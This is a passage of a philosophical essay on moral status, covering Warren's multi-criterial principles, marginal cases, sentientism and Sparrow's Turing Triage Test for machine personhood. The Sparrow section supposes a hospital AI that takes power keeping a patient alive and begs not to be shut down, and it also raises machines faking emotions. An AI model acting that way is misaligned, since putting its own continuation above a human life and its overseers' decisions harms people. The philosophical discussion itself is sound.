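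Taylor's hardest problem is how to settle conflicts between humans and other living things, which we kill whenever we eat, wash or take antibiotics. He offers principles for doing so, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he cannot justify them by saying that humans matter more than bacteria, because he holds that all organisms have equal worth.

Membership of a community is a different kind of candidate because it depends on a being's relations to others. Robert Nozick suggested that members of a species may owe one another special concern, somewhat as members of a family do. A human infant would then have a claim on us even though it cannot reason. But McMahan objects that moral status should give reasons to every moral agent. If a Martian found an abandoned baby, the baby's membership of the human community would give the Martian no reason to spare it. Social communities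 also include many pets, so the proposal may give dogs stronger claims than its defenders want. Membership seems more promising as an addition to other properties, which is how Warren uses it.

### Warren's seven principles

Warren gives the most fully developed list view. The blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, in *Warren's Multi-Criterial Theory of Moral Status* (2008), divides her seven principles into three that depend on what a being is like in itself and four that depend on its relations. In paraphrase, they are:

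1. **Respect for life.** We need a good reason to kill or harm any living organism, and the reason must be consistent with the other six principles.
2. **Anti-cruelty.** We may kill sentient beings or make them suffer only if we have no other feasible way to pursue an important goal. The goal must matter to humans, or to others whose status is stronger than sentience alone can provide, and pursuing it must not violate the principles below.
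3. **Agents' rights.** All moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty.
4. **Human rights.** Humans who are sentient but are not moral agents have the same rights as moral agents, as far as their capacities and principle 3 allow.
5. **Ecological importance.** Living things that matter to their ecosystem have a stronger status than they would have on their own account. Species and habitats can gain status in this way too, though they are not organisms.
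6. **Interspecific communities.** Animals that belong to a community with humans have a stronger status than similar animals outside it.
7. **Transitivity of respect.** Moral agents should respect one another's judgements about what has moral status, where this is feasible and consistent with the other principles.

The table applies them to a newborn baby, a dog and a tree.

| Principle | Newborn | Dog | Tree |
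|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect for life | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| 2. Anti-cruelty | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| 3. Agents' rights | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 4. Human rights | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 5. Ecological importance | Does not apply | Applies if its ecosystem depends on it | Applies if its ecosystem depends on it |
| 6. Interspecific communities | Does not apply | Applies if it lives with people | Does not apply |
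| 7. Transitivity of respect | Applies if others give it status | Applies if others give it status | Applies if others give it status, as with a sacred tree |

The newborn has a right to life as strong as an adult's, but has no use yet for most liberties. The dog has no such right, but we still need a serious reason to kill it. That reason must be more serious if the dog is somebody's companion than if it has always lived wild. An ordinary tree has only the weak protection of the first principle. If the newborn lacked the higher brain and could never be conscious, the fourth principle would not cover it, because that principle requires sentience.

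The principles also interact. Suppose goats are eating the last few trees of a rare species on an island. The first and fifth principles protect the trees, and the first and second protect the goats. Under Warren's account, we may kill the goats only if we cannot feasibly fence them out or move them, and only if saving the trees matters enough to humans or to others with a stronger status than the goats. Most people would probably say much the same. Warren regards this closeness to common sense as a merit of using several criteria, and Warnock agrees.

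However, a list can match common sense without explaining it. A newborn and a dog may have similar minds, but the fourth principle gives only the newborn the full rights of an adult. If we ask why, the answer "because it is human" restates the belief we wanted to understand. The seventh principle has a different problem. If I avoid damaging a stone because you hold it sacred, my reason seems to be respect for you. I am then not acting for the stone's sake, so the stone has no moral status in the usual sense.

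Lovering objects to Warren's willingness to give plants and species moral status for practical reasons, such as humanity's long-term survival. If practical ends can settle who has moral status, a racist could argue that only white people should have full status because this would help white people flourish. Lovering thinks Warren's most promising reply is that practical considerations may never override principles based on a being's own properties. People of every race are moral agents, so the third principle protects them all. This reply works, but it ranks some items on the list above others, so Warren needs a reason for the ranking.

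### How the properties combine

Two philosophers could agree on every item on a list and still rank beings differently, because they combine the items differently. To see how, give each being an invented score from 0 to 10 for sentience (s), rational agency (a) and membership of a human community (c), and one point for being alive (l). Here are three possible rules:

- **Any one property suffices:** a being has moral status if s, a, c or l is above 0, and all beings with status have it equally.
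- **Properties add up:** a being's status is s + a + c + l.
- **Properties set thresholds:** a being has full status if a ≥ 5 or c ≥ 8. Otherwise it has partial status if s ≥ 1, and minimal status if it is merely alive.

| Being | s | a | c | l | Any one suffices | Adding up | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | Status | 28 | Full |
| Newborn | 6 | 0 | 9 | 1 | Status | 16 | Full |
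| Pet dog | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Status | 18 | Partial |
| Wild dog | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Status | 12 | Partial |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Status | 1 | Minimal |

The newborn has the same status as the pet dog under the "any one" rule, a lower status when we add the scores, and a higher one when we use thresholds. If life is on the list, the "any one" rule also makes the tree equal to everyone else. Hardly anyone believes that, so philosophers who include life usually need some way of ranking beings as well.

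Adding up the scores requires weighting them. If we count community membership double, the newborn scores 25 and the dog 24, so their order reverses even though nothing about either has changed. A philosopher who can't justify the weights independently may just be choosing the ones that produce the ranking she already believed in. Adding up also gives adults unequal moral status, since some score higher than others.

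Thresholds avoid that inequality, but their results depend on where we put them. If we lower the threshold for community membership from 8 to 6, the pet dog gains full status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* presents this as a general problem, because whatever level we choose, there is a slightly lower one, and no principled reason why so small a difference should matter so much. Many philosophers answer that a threshold may be vague without being arbitrary. According to the paper, this answer confuses vagueness with arbitrariness. A line is vague if some cases are neither clearly above nor clearly below it, but arbitrary if we have no good reason to put it even roughly where we did.

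The paper concludes that we need thresholds but should make the step at each one modest. Someone who only just qualifies as a person would then matter only moderately more than an animal just below the line. If all persons are equal, every other person would also matter only moderately more than that animal. So we cannot hold both that all persons are equal and that every person is far superior to every animal.

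Warren's account mixes rules. Moral agency works as a threshold for full rights, and community membership adds to whatever status an animal already has.

### Kagan on degrees of status

In *How to Count Animals* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees. He thinks all sentient animals have it, but that an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's similar interests. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the elephant's status is 0.5, the lizard's is 0.1, and each has a pain of size 10. If we multiply status by the size of the interest, relieving the elephant's pain has a moral value of 5 and relieving the lizard's has a moral value of 1. Singer would give both pains the same value.

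One of Kagan's reasons appeals to fairness, which many people think requires giving priority to those who are worst off. Even the best mouse life has much less in it than an ordinary human life. If mice had the same moral status as humans, fairness would seem to require us to divert enormous resources to them. Kagan finds this incredible and concludes that a mouse's claims are weaker. The argument is not decisive, because someone could instead conclude that the principle of fairness is wrong or that it doesn't apply between species.

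### Humans who lack the cognitive properties

The best-known objection to lists of cognitive properties is the argument from marginal cases, a name many people dislike because of what it implies about the humans it describes. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Suppose that a being has full moral status only if it has some sophisticated mental capacity, such as rational agency.
2. Some humans lack that capacity, including newborns and people with the most severe cognitive impairments.
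3. These humans nevertheless have full moral status.
4. So full moral status does not require the capacity.

A simpler capacity would also qualify many animals, so anyone who wants to keep the common belief has to find some other difference between these humans and other animals. Robert Sparrow criticizes lists of cognitive properties by considering machines instead.

One reply appeals to **potential**, since a newborn will normally learn to reason and a dog never will. Joel Feinberg objected that the potential to become something doesn't usually give one the rights that come with being it. A potential president of the United States, for example, has no right to command the army. Defenders answer that potential does sometimes change how we should treat someone. We give scholarships to promising young musicians, and we would wrong children if we did nothing to prepare them for adult life.

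Tooley tested this reply with an imaginary drug that would cause a kitten to grow up with a mind like ours. He thought it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the drug, or to stop it from taking effect once the kitten had received it. If he is right, the potential for reason doesn't give a being a right to life. A defender of potential can say that the kitten's potential comes from the drug, whereas the newborn's is part of its normal development. But even if this difference matters, the argument doesn't cover people whose impairments are permanent, or infants who will die before they can reason.

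**Species membership** covers all of these humans, but counting only the human species is arbitrary. If there were intelligent Martians, a severely impaired human would have full status, but a severely impaired Martian with a similar mind would not. We could fix this by counting every species whose members are typically intelligent. In objection, McMahan asks us to suppose that scientists make some chimpanzees as intelligent as we are, and that these "Superchimps" come to outnumber the others. Intelligence would then be typical of chimpanzees, so an ordinary chimpanzee would gain full status even though nothing about it had changed.

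Timothy Hsiao tries to avoid such problems by saying that every human has, by nature, a "root capacity" for rationality, even if it never develops. Puryear criticises this idea and argues that sentience is a more plausible basis for moral status. There may still be practical reasons to give legal rights to whole species, as Raffael Fasel proposes. *In Defence of Sentient Rights* (Cochrane, 2026) replies that the law should not put convenience ahead of what matters morally, and that Fasel's approach could delay progress for animals.

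Another reply holds that sentience guarantees a minimum moral status, so nobody may treat an impaired human as a mere thing. But sentience gives these humans full status only if it gives dogs full status too, a result Regan welcomes. Others say an infant and a dog can have equal status while the infant has more to lose, because of the future ahead of it. This works for most infants, but an infant certain to die within weeks may have no more to lose than a dog.

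Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum offer a less familiar reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with the example of learning the piano. A beginner who slowly presses the right keys under a teacher's guidance is already playing, though incompletely. Likewise, a baby who takes turns smiling with a parent may be following a rule, and so reasoning, incompletely. Many people with permanent impairments take part in similar activities with carers who reasonably use full human development as a guide. A dog doesn't, because it can flourish completely without learning to reason.

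This explains how two beings with similar minds could differ in status, without relying on species alone. But it shows only that the baby has a *higher* status than the dog, and the baby's status may still fall short of full status. The explanation also depends heavily on what carers can reasonably aim at, and some readers will suspect that appealing to human flourishing reintroduces species membership.

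A list view can answer the argument from marginal cases more simply by adding another item, as Warren does with her fourth principle. But full moral status then has two unrelated sources, and defenders of the view still have to explain why the new item matters.

### Does sentience make the other properties redundant?

Perry argues that one property, which he calls the capacity to value, can replace the whole list. A being has this capacity if it has experiences that matter to it, so the capacity is close to sentience in the narrow sense. Perry uses it to explain dignity, which he defines as a status that brings rights and intrinsic worth.

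Perry's argument resembles Korsgaard's but ends with the capacity to value rather than with rational agency. Someone who runs off with a dog's ball wrongs the dog because the ball matters to her, and it matters only because there is a being to whom it can matter. The dog's capacity to value explains this without any mention of reason. Perry then argues that the other items on the list get their value in the same way. Running fast is valuable to an animal that wants to escape, ancient forests are valuable to beings who depend on them or love them, and rational agency is valuable to agents because it helps them achieve what they care about.

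Perry adds that we have to justify each basic value we posit, while a value we can derive from another needs no further justification. If the capacity to value explains why agency matters, a theory that also makes agency a basic source of status adds an assumption it doesn't need. This argument is stronger than a mere preference for short lists, but it depends on whether the importance of agency can be derived from the capacity to value.

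For rational agency, this is open to question. Suppose an adult who understands the consequences refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Most people think doctors should respect her decision, even if they are sure she would later be glad to have been overruled. It is hard to explain this by saying that her agency helps her get what she values, since here it may do the opposite. A pluralist, who thinks status has several sources, can say that we owe her choices respect as well as concern for her good. But the patient is also sentient, so the example suggests that agency changes *how* we should treat a being that already matters, but doesn't show that agency could make a being matter on its own.

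Pluralists also argue that sentience alone cannot explain differences of degree. If a dog and a human have equal status and we can save only one, it may seem that we should toss a coin. Warren adds that ploughing a field kills many small animals, so giving their strong interests the same weight as ours would apparently forbid ploughing. Perry holds that needless pain wrongs a human, a dog and a shrimp in the same *kind* of way, though not necessarily to the same degree. A monist, who accepts only one source of status, can therefore say that we should save the human because she has more to lose. This answer is less convincing for ploughing, which may kill a great many animals for each person it feeds.

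Even the appeal to what each being has to lose has difficulty explaining the wrongness of killing. A person of ninety usually loses much less by dying than a person of twenty, yet most of us think that murdering one is as wrong as murdering the other. McMahan calls this the equal wrongness of killing. If the wrongness of killing a person doesn't depend on how much she loses, it is unclear why the size of the loss should explain why killing a human is worse than killing a dog. Pluralists can say that the size of the loss affects how wrong a killing is only when the victim is not a rational agent.

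In *Why Sentience Should be the Only Basis of Moral Status* (2024), Perry argues that the moral distinction between persons and other sentient beings is untenable, and that we should favour animals' interests far more often than we now suppose. Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, objects that an undifferentiated idea of sentience cannot support equal standing for all sentient animals.

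But differences of degree do not by themselves favour a list, because sentience also comes in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* reads Kagan as holding that an animal's status rises with its degree of sentience. A monist could accept that view and rank the elephant above the lizard on this single ground. She could not easily rank all humans above all dogs, however, because there is little reason to think that a dog's pain is fainter than a newborn's, or that an adult who feels things intensely matters more than one who doesn't. To get the ranking most people believe in, she would have to count something besides sentience.

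## What did Robert Sparrow argue about machines, and does he require experience?

In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Robert Sparrow used imagined future machines to argue that it is wrong to think of persons' moral status as rising with their mental capacities. If it did, humans would have the highest status only until something had greater capacities than ours. Later writers cite him on whether a machine must be able to suffer before it can matter morally. He thinks that machines feel nothing, and this is part of his case that they cannot be persons. But he denies that any particular capacity, including the capacity to suffer, is what makes someone a person.

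### A hospital with too little power

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that we accept a machine as intelligent if it could pass for a human in a typed conversation. Sparrow asks whether a machine could take a human's place in a moral dilemma.

Sparrow asks you to imagine that you are the senior medical officer of a hospital that uses an AI to help diagnose patients. The AI learns, reasons independently and talks so well over the telephone that nobody can tell it isn't human. Two patients are on life support when a fire destroys the hospital's transformer. The backup system will soon have enough power for only one of them, and if you do nothing, both will die. The AI, which has its own battery, advises you on which patient is more likely to recover. You choose one of them, and the decision may haunt you for years.

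Then the AI's battery starts to fail, and it draws on the power that is keeping the surviving patient alive. If you switch the AI off, its circuit boards will fuse and it will never run again. If you turn off the patient's life support instead, the patient will die. If you do neither, you will lose both. The AI begs you to let it go on existing.

Sparrow claims that machines will have become persons when choosing between the patient and the AI is "a moral dilemma of roughly the same difficulty" as choosing between the two patients. This requires good grounds for deciding either way, not just feeling sorry about the machine, so it must sometimes be legitimate to save the machine and let the human die. To limit the comparison to the patient and the AI, he stipulates that no other lives are at stake. The patient is not a doctor whose advice others urgently need, and the hospital can manage without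 the AI until it finds another source of advice.

Even with these stipulations, the choice can depend on what each being stands to lose, as with the human and the rabbit. A machine could therefore be a person even if it were easy to choose a particular patient over it. So the test works best when applied to many possible cases. If it would never be reasonable to save the machine, even when it had at least as much to lose as the human, then it is not a person.

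A machine that failed the test could still have partial moral status. Sparrow accepts that moral standing comes in degrees, with fish having less than dogs and dogs less than great apes. He says intelligent machines might belong somewhere on this scale. A dog put in the machine's place would also fail the test, but few people would conclude that dogs don't matter.

### How machines could outrank us

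Sparrow begins by accepting the hopes of AI enthusiasts. He assumes that a machine able to pass Turing's test would be self-conscious as well as intelligent, and would have projects that matter to it, because ordinary conversation involves talking about one's past, feelings and ambitions. He admits that this is controversial, but his argument requires only that some future machines will have these qualities, however we identify them.

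He then considers an account of persons that he associates with Peter Singer and Michael Tooley, on which a being of any species is a person if it has the right capacities. He argues roughly as follows:

1. A being's claim to be a person depends on capacities such as self-consciousness, reasoning and having long-term projects, and the claim is stronger the more of these capacities it has.
2. Some future machines will have these capacities to the same extent as humans.
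3. Humans do not mark the upper limit of any of these capacities, so engineers could go on to build machines that have much more of them.
4. Such machines would have a stronger claim to be persons than any human has.
5. So whenever we had to choose, we would be obliged to save the machine and let the human die.

The third step relies on biological limits that we have and a machine would not. A machine could follow longer chains of reasoning and remember exactly what it was thinking at any moment of its existence. It could also expect to last far longer than we do, and so take up projects that reach into the distant future.

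Adding the capacity for pleasure and pain to the list doesn't help. If a machine could feel pain through circuits that do the work of our pain receptors, engineers could give it more of them than we have receptors, and it might then suffer more than we can. The argument therefore also applies to sentientists who think moral status rises with the intensity of a being's feelings.

Sparrow expects a brief period in which humans and machines are evenly matched and choosing which to save is a dilemma. After that, we would always have to save the machine. He hopes that at least some readers will find this so hard to believe that they reject the account of persons that led to it. For those readers, the argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a view by showing it has an absurd consequence.

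The first step of Sparrow's argument is the weakest, because someone can base personhood on capacities without holding that a greater capacity brings a stronger claim. On Mary Anne Warren's view, for example, all moral agents have equal basic rights, so a brilliant machine would have the same basic rights as a slow-witted human, and choosing between them would be an ordinary dilemma. Warren would still have to accept that it could be right to let a human die to save a machine. But that seems much less absurd given the argument's assumption that the machine has hopes, knows it is about to end and cares about what it will leave unfinished. Sparrow's description of it as "a device of metal and plastic" is true, but covers only what it is made of.

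Some of Sparrow's opponents already accept conclusions of this kind. As he points out, Singer thinks we might sometimes have to save an adult chimpanzee and let a brain-damaged human baby die. A philosopher who accepts that is unlikely to give up the theory just because it sometimes favours a machine.

### The sentence about suffering

Sparrow considers an objection that someone might raise against his reductio. The objector argues that he has simply stipulated that his machines are self-conscious, and that it is far from clear they could suffer. Perhaps only living creatures with nervous systems like ours feel pain, and a robot that backs away from a flame is in pain only figuratively. The objection ends with the line that unless machines can suffer, they "cannot be appropriate objects for moral concern at all". Read on its own, this line looks like a statement of affective sentientism,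 but Sparrow writes it as part of the objection.

Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, quotes the sentence and is careful to write that Sparrow "reports the view". Her own position is close to the objector's. She argues that there is little reason to expect robots ever to feel pain, because they have no nervous systems or living bodies, and that if they can't, it is not clear that they deserve moral concern. Other authors cite the test without this sentence. For example, *How could we know when a robot was a moral patient* lists it in a note among works on the moral standing of robots.

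Sparrow says he has "a great deal of sympathy" with the objection, but he first explains how a functionalist would answer it. According to functionalism, a state is pain because of what it does, such as making a creature avoid whatever caused it, and not because of what the creature is made of. A machine would therefore be in pain if its internal states played the same role as our pains. Sparrow thinks this reply should persuade anyone who already accepts that a machine passing Turing's test is intelligent. If a silicon machine can have beliefs and desires, we need some reason to deny that it can have pains, and he tries to give one later in the paper.

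Sparrow agrees with the objector that machines cannot suffer, and he relies on this when he argues that they are not persons. He says we can't take seriously someone who claims to grieve for a machine, because we can't seriously entertain the idea that machines feel anything. On this view, a being that we had to regard as feeling nothing could not be a person, so to that extent he does require experience.

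But the objector says that a being incapable of suffering deserves no moral concern at all, whereas Sparrow's argument is about persons. He does not say whether a machine without feelings could have some lesser status, though his reasons for denying machines an inner life would also remove the most obvious basis for that status. Those reasons come from how we use concepts such as pain, grief and remorse, while the objector makes a biological point about nervous systems.

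He also rejects the way the objector reasons, from a property to moral status. Coeckelbergh (2015) finds the same inference in debates about robots. Sparrow denies that we recognise persons by such an inference. When a man burns his hand, we see that he is in pain, and sympathy is part of how we see it. We don't first establish that he can suffer and then conclude that he deserves sympathy. Sparrow would probably accept that every person has experiences, but he wouldn't accept that we could check for the capacity for experience as a separate qualification before deciding whether remorse or sympathy made sense.

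### Remorse and "an attitude towards a soul"

Sparrow's own account draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and on two philosophers influenced by him, Peter Winch and Raimond Gaita. They hold that we can't understand a concept apart from the way people live with it, including what they feel, do and can sensibly say. For Sparrow, a person is the kind of creature whose presence makes certain moral and emotional responses appropriate, and sometimes mandatory. The most important are remorse, grief and sympathy.

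He returns to the choice between the two patients and argues that whichever one you save, you will have grounds for remorse, even if you could not have decided differently. You might not feel any, perhaps because a greater tragedy soon follows. But if you couldn't imagine feeling remorse, you would not have understood why the choice was a dilemma.

Following Gaita, Sparrow adds that remorse is directed at the victim, not at the moral rule that was broken. Someone who feels it may see the dead patient's face in dreams or be tormented by the memory of her voice. Grief and sympathy are also responses to a particular individual. The choice between the patient and the AI is a dilemma of the same kind only if it makes sense for someone to be haunted for years by what they did to the AI, and Sparrow thinks it does not. A machine can have quirks that distinguish it from other machines, but he denies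 that these could ever amount to a personality with an inner life.

People say that their laptops are sulking, and a few say they grieve when a device breaks, but Sparrow doubts that they mean it literally. If you really believed that your car could suffer, you would have to think other people callous for ignoring its suffering, and hardly anyone thinks that. He adds that if somebody did seriously believe her car could suffer, we would have to conclude that she was misusing the language. His point is that concepts lose their meaning if we stretch them too far from the responses that normally accompany them.

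To explain why the concepts don't extend to machines, Sparrow imagines one that looks like a filing cabinet with many small lights on the front. The lights flash in patterns complex enough to match our pain responses and other mental states. An engineer tells us which pattern means the machine is in great pain and which means it is happy, and we change how we treat it. Then she comes back flustered because she has been reading the wrong manual. The patterns mean something else, and we should have been treating the machine quite differently.

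We might now wonder whether she has the right manual this time, or whether the machine is manipulating us by displaying emotions it doesn't have. Sparrow claims that once we have these doubts, nothing can settle them. However closely we study the machine's structure and behaviour, we can't establish that it feels what it seems to feel, or that it feels anything.

Sparrow thinks our relation to other people is entirely different from our relation to machines. We wince when someone cracks their head, and we look into a person's face while we bandage their wound. These reactions express what Winch, following Wittgenstein, calls "an attitude towards a soul". We could not believe that other people have minds without first having this attitude. We can suspect that a particular person is faking only because we are certain in ordinary cases. He thinks someone who doubted that people in general have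 inner lives would be confused rather than rigorous.

### Androids and organic artefacts

Sparrow seems to give two answers to whether a machine with an expressive face and body would do better than the faceless filing cabinet. In his abstract he says that machines can't pass the test *until* they have bodies and faces with expressive capacities like ours, which suggests that they might pass once they do. But in the paper itself he argues that even an android that looked exactly like a human would fail. It might fool us for a while, but once we learned that someone had designed it, we would begin to wonder whether its expressions matched anything inside, and would decide that it had only ever been a clever imitation.

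The two statements are consistent if an expressive body is necessary but not sufficient for passing the test. Sparrow also says that a person seems to have to be a creature of "flesh and blood", though he admits that this is more controversial. He allows in a footnote that an AI made of organic material might pass, as might a cyborg in which a silicon-based AI controlled an organic body. The table shows these cases, assuming that the organic AI would have an expressive body.

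| Being | Expressive face and body | Flesh and blood | Known to be an artefact | Sparrow's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing-cabinet machine | No | No | Yes | Fails |
| Android | Yes, by hypothesis | No | Yes | Fails |
| Organic AI or cyborg | Yes | Yes, at least in part | Yes | Left open |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | No | Person |

The android and the organic AI are both expressive, and we know that both are artefacts. According to the table, they differ only in what they are made of. Sparrow says the android fails because someone designed it, but someone designed the organic AI too. If being designed is a reason to doubt that a machine feels anything, both should fail, unless flesh removes the doubt. We would then need to know why it does, since an engineer could presumably also build flesh that smiled without feeling anything.

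Sparrow suspects that our response to an organic AI would depend partly on whether we saw it as an individual with its own history of coming into being, or as a manufactured "unit" that we could replace. Individuality is a more promising criterion than flesh, because remorse is about losing someone irreplaceable. But an AI made of silicon could have an individual history too. The diagnostic AI in the hospital learns from its work, and if its makers kept no copy, nothing else would have its memories once its circuit boards had fused. We also wouldn't think that a human had stopped being a person if we learned that someone had made a perfect copy of her.

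### Saying it and meaning it

Sparrow (2012) revises the test in *Can machines be people?*. A sufficiently deranged person might already agonise over switching off a computer, so the fact that somebody faces a dilemma cannot show that a machine is a person. He now says that a machine passes only if a *reasonable* person would face one.

He adds this condition because people are easy to fool. Designers of robot toys such as Furby and of research robots such as Kismet have deliberately exploited our readiness to see feelings in machines. He compares people who mourn machines with observers who looked through weak telescopes and reported canals on Mars. The weight an observation deserves depends on who made it and how. So even if many people grieved for machines, we would still have to ask whether their grief was reasonable.

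In the same chapter, Sparrow distinguishes what we can say from what we can seriously mean. If a volunteer in an experiment refuses to hit a robot and says she didn't want to cause it pain, she may be speaking as if it could feel pain without believing that it can. To find out, Sparrow would look at what else she does over a longer period, such as whether she would bury the robot and mark its grave, as she might for a pet she loved, or turn to her friends for emotional support after "killing" it.

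He also asks academics who expect machines to become more intelligent than people whether they really believe that we would then have to save an AI and let a person die. He asks those who think AI research might create a species that succeeds ours why they aren't calling for a public debate about whether to ban the research. He suspects that academics make many claims about the ethics of AI that they would not make soberly outside a seminar.

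These are fair tests of sincerity, but a sincere belief can be wrong, and people can be right about something they don't yet live by. Many people accept the arguments against factory farming and still eat factory-farmed meat. Their behaviour is some evidence of how seriously they take those arguments, but very little evidence of whether chickens matter morally.

In the 2012 chapter, Sparrow also argues that a machine would have to be a person before it could be a moral agent, because only persons can be moral agents. Many lists of morally relevant properties instead treat moral agency as enough for full moral status. His argument is that a moral agent is responsible for its actions, and we can hold a machine responsible only if we could punish it. If we could punish it, we could also punish it unjustly, which would wrong it. But nothing we do can wrong a machine that has no moral standing,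 so such a machine could not be a moral agent.

The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. We can wrong a dog by beating it for something it didn't do, even if dogs have only partial moral status. So the argument shows at most that a moral agent must have some moral standing. Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) also draws on Gaita, but it is about whether machines could act ethically, not whether we could wrong them. He argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not just for anyone in a similar situation.

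### Is the argument circular?

Sparrow comes close to saying that the test is circular. He admits that once we require the person choosing to be reasonable, asking whether it is reasonable to care about the "deaths" of machines is the same as asking whether machines have moral standing. So nobody could use the test to discover whether a machine is a person. He still thinks it is useful as a thought experiment, because it makes clear that anyone who believes in machine persons has to accept that it might sometimes be reasonable to let a human die to save a machine.

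This use of the test is legitimate but modest, because it doesn't show that the belief is false and will trouble only those who find the commitment hard to accept.

Sparrow's account of persons is circular in another way. We recognise persons partly by responding to them with remorse, grief and sympathy. These responses are appropriate only towards a being with an inner life, but our confidence that others have inner lives depends in turn on such responses. Sparrow would not regard this as a mistake, since he says that the concepts depend on one another. A circular account can still describe accurately how our concepts fit together, but it is less useful for settling a disagreement. If someone thinks that remorse towards a conscious machine would be appropriate, telling her that she is misusing the word "remorse" only restates the disagreement.

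### Recognising a person and being one

The filing cabinet example suggests that we couldn't tell whether a machine was in pain, but it doesn't follow that the machine feels nothing. We can't tell how many fish were in the Atlantic on a given day in 1500, but there was a definite number.

A functionalist would also object to how Sparrow sets up the example. On her view, we can identify the machine's pains without a manual by learning what its states do, and in particular whether damage causes them and whether they make the machine protect itself and avoid similar damage in future. The engineer's mistake shows that flashing lights are arbitrary signs, which we can misread just as we can misread a foreign word for "pain". This is a good reason to distrust the display, but it isn't evidence against functionalism. Sparrow gives no further argument for his claim that no study of the machine's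 internal structure could help.

His own hospital example also raises a difficulty. A patient on life support may be unconscious and have no expression, and some conscious patients are too paralysed to move even their eyes. We would still feel remorse for letting them die. Sparrow can reply that they are creatures of a *kind* that normally has an expressive face and body, and he does define a person as a creature of a certain kind. But this reply resembles the appeal to species membership and faces the same objections.

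In *Can machines be people*, Sparrow considers the suspicion that our refusal to recognise machine persons could be something like racism. He answers that he has never made a machine's moral standing depend on whether we in fact recognise it, since our actual responses might differ from those we *should* have. He claims that we can only think about machine persons using the concepts we possess, and that those concepts come with conditions for applying them properly. He isn't predicting how people will respond, since human psychology might turn out to be prejudiced.

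This answers the crudest version of the complaint. However, Sparrow concedes that his view may leave room for machines whose moral standing we could never recognise. He says he can't settle the matter there. He adds only that such a limit on what we can seriously believe is no less plausible than the idea that we can reach reliable conclusions using concepts cut off from the judgements that give them their meaning.

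Sparrow concedes that there could be machine persons we can't recognise, so he has not shown that machines aren't persons. He has shown at most that we are not in a position to say seriously that they are. The machine in the hospital could still be a person, with a great deal at stake in how it is treated.

### Does the doubt spread to other people and animals?

If the possibility of faking is enough to undermine our belief in a machine's feelings, it might seem to undermine our belief in other people's feelings too. Sparrow replies that we doubt other people's feelings only in particular cases, against a background of certainty that we don't have with machines. That seems to describe how we live now, but people who grew up among androids, and worked and argued with them every day, might become just as certain about them. Sparrow would say that learning how the androids were made ought to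 destroy that certainty. But learning how a human brain works doesn't destroy our certainty about humans, so he has to explain why knowledge of design is different.

Knowing how a machine was designed can reasonably change what we infer from its behaviour, though not quite for the reason Sparrow gives. Sharkey mentions that Furby's makers programmed it to say "Me scared" when someone held it upside down. Once we know this, the words give us no reason to think that the toy is scared, because we can fully explain them without supposing that it feels anything. But this is an ordinary argument from evidence, which further evidence could in principle outweigh, so it doesn't support a doubt that nothing could ever remove.

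Animals are a harder case for Sparrow. An octopus has no human face, and fish have few expressions most of us can read. If we could take suffering seriously only in creatures that look like us in the right ways, we might have to dismiss the pain of animals that very probably feel it. Sparrow acknowledges in a footnote that animals are an important borderline case but says the question is too large for his paper. He cites Vicki Hearne and Cora Diamond for the view that our relationships with animals are closer to our relationships with people than we usually recognise. This may be right about dogs and horses. For fish, Sharkey and many others look to evidence such as a central nervous system and whether painkillers change the animal's behaviour. Scientists have used such evidence to infer pain in creatures towards which few people have "an attitude towards a soul". This suggests that inference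 can extend our moral concern where our immediate responses fail.

### Do the two halves of the argument fit together?

Sparrow's reductio and his doubts about machines also weaken each other. In the reductio, we suppose that machines are self-conscious and care about their projects, because only then does the capacity account of persons imply that we must save them. But he later argues that we can't seriously believe that a machine has thoughts or feelings. If he is right, a defender of the capacity account can agree and say that machines aren't persons because they lack the relevant capacities. Her account then never requires anyone to let a patient die for the sake of a machine.

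Sparrow might answer that the account still has absurd implications for a machine that *did* have those capacities. But that reply relies on our intuitions about a being that, by his own argument, we can't seriously imagine. Someone who finds it monstrous to save the AI may not believe that it is sentient. If so, her reaction is what a sentientist would expect, and it gives her no reason to abandon the idea that moral status depends on a being's properties.

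## Must the experience be pleasant or unpleasant?

Affective sentientism implies that philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel anything good or bad, don't matter for their own sake. Chalmers finds this so hard to believe that he thinks the view is almost obviously false.

Unlike humans, Chalmers's Vulcans never eat for pleasure and show no anger or joy. But they perceive, think and act, and they may devote themselves to science or to helping the people around them because they judge these goals to be important. Chalmers knows of no human like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain, experiences little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

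### An hour's drive

Suppose a runaway trolley will kill either one ordinary human or five Vulcans. Chalmers thinks we should not kill the Vulcans to save the human. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill one Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

Neither case shows that Vulcans have *full* moral status. If a Vulcan mattered a quarter as much as a human, five of them would still outweigh one human, and a being that mattered far less could still matter more than an hour in the car. Chalmers's claim that they have full status rests on a further judgement that killing a Vulcan is roughly as serious as killing a human and much more serious than killing a chicken. He allows that feelings might decide a choice between one human and one Vulcan, for example if the human had a joyful life ahead. He also wouldn't want to become a Vulcan, because he thinks their experience is greatly impoverished, but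 a being with an impoverished life can still matter.

Chalmers thinks the question may become practical for machines. Engineers have standard ways of building analogues of perception and thought into AI systems, but not of feelings, so there could be conscious machines before there are machines that feel good or bad. If affective sentientism is true, it would be permissible to use such machines as tools, and engineers might leave feelings out on purpose to avoid causing harm. If it is false, we could still seriously wrong machines that have no feelings.

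### People who feel very little

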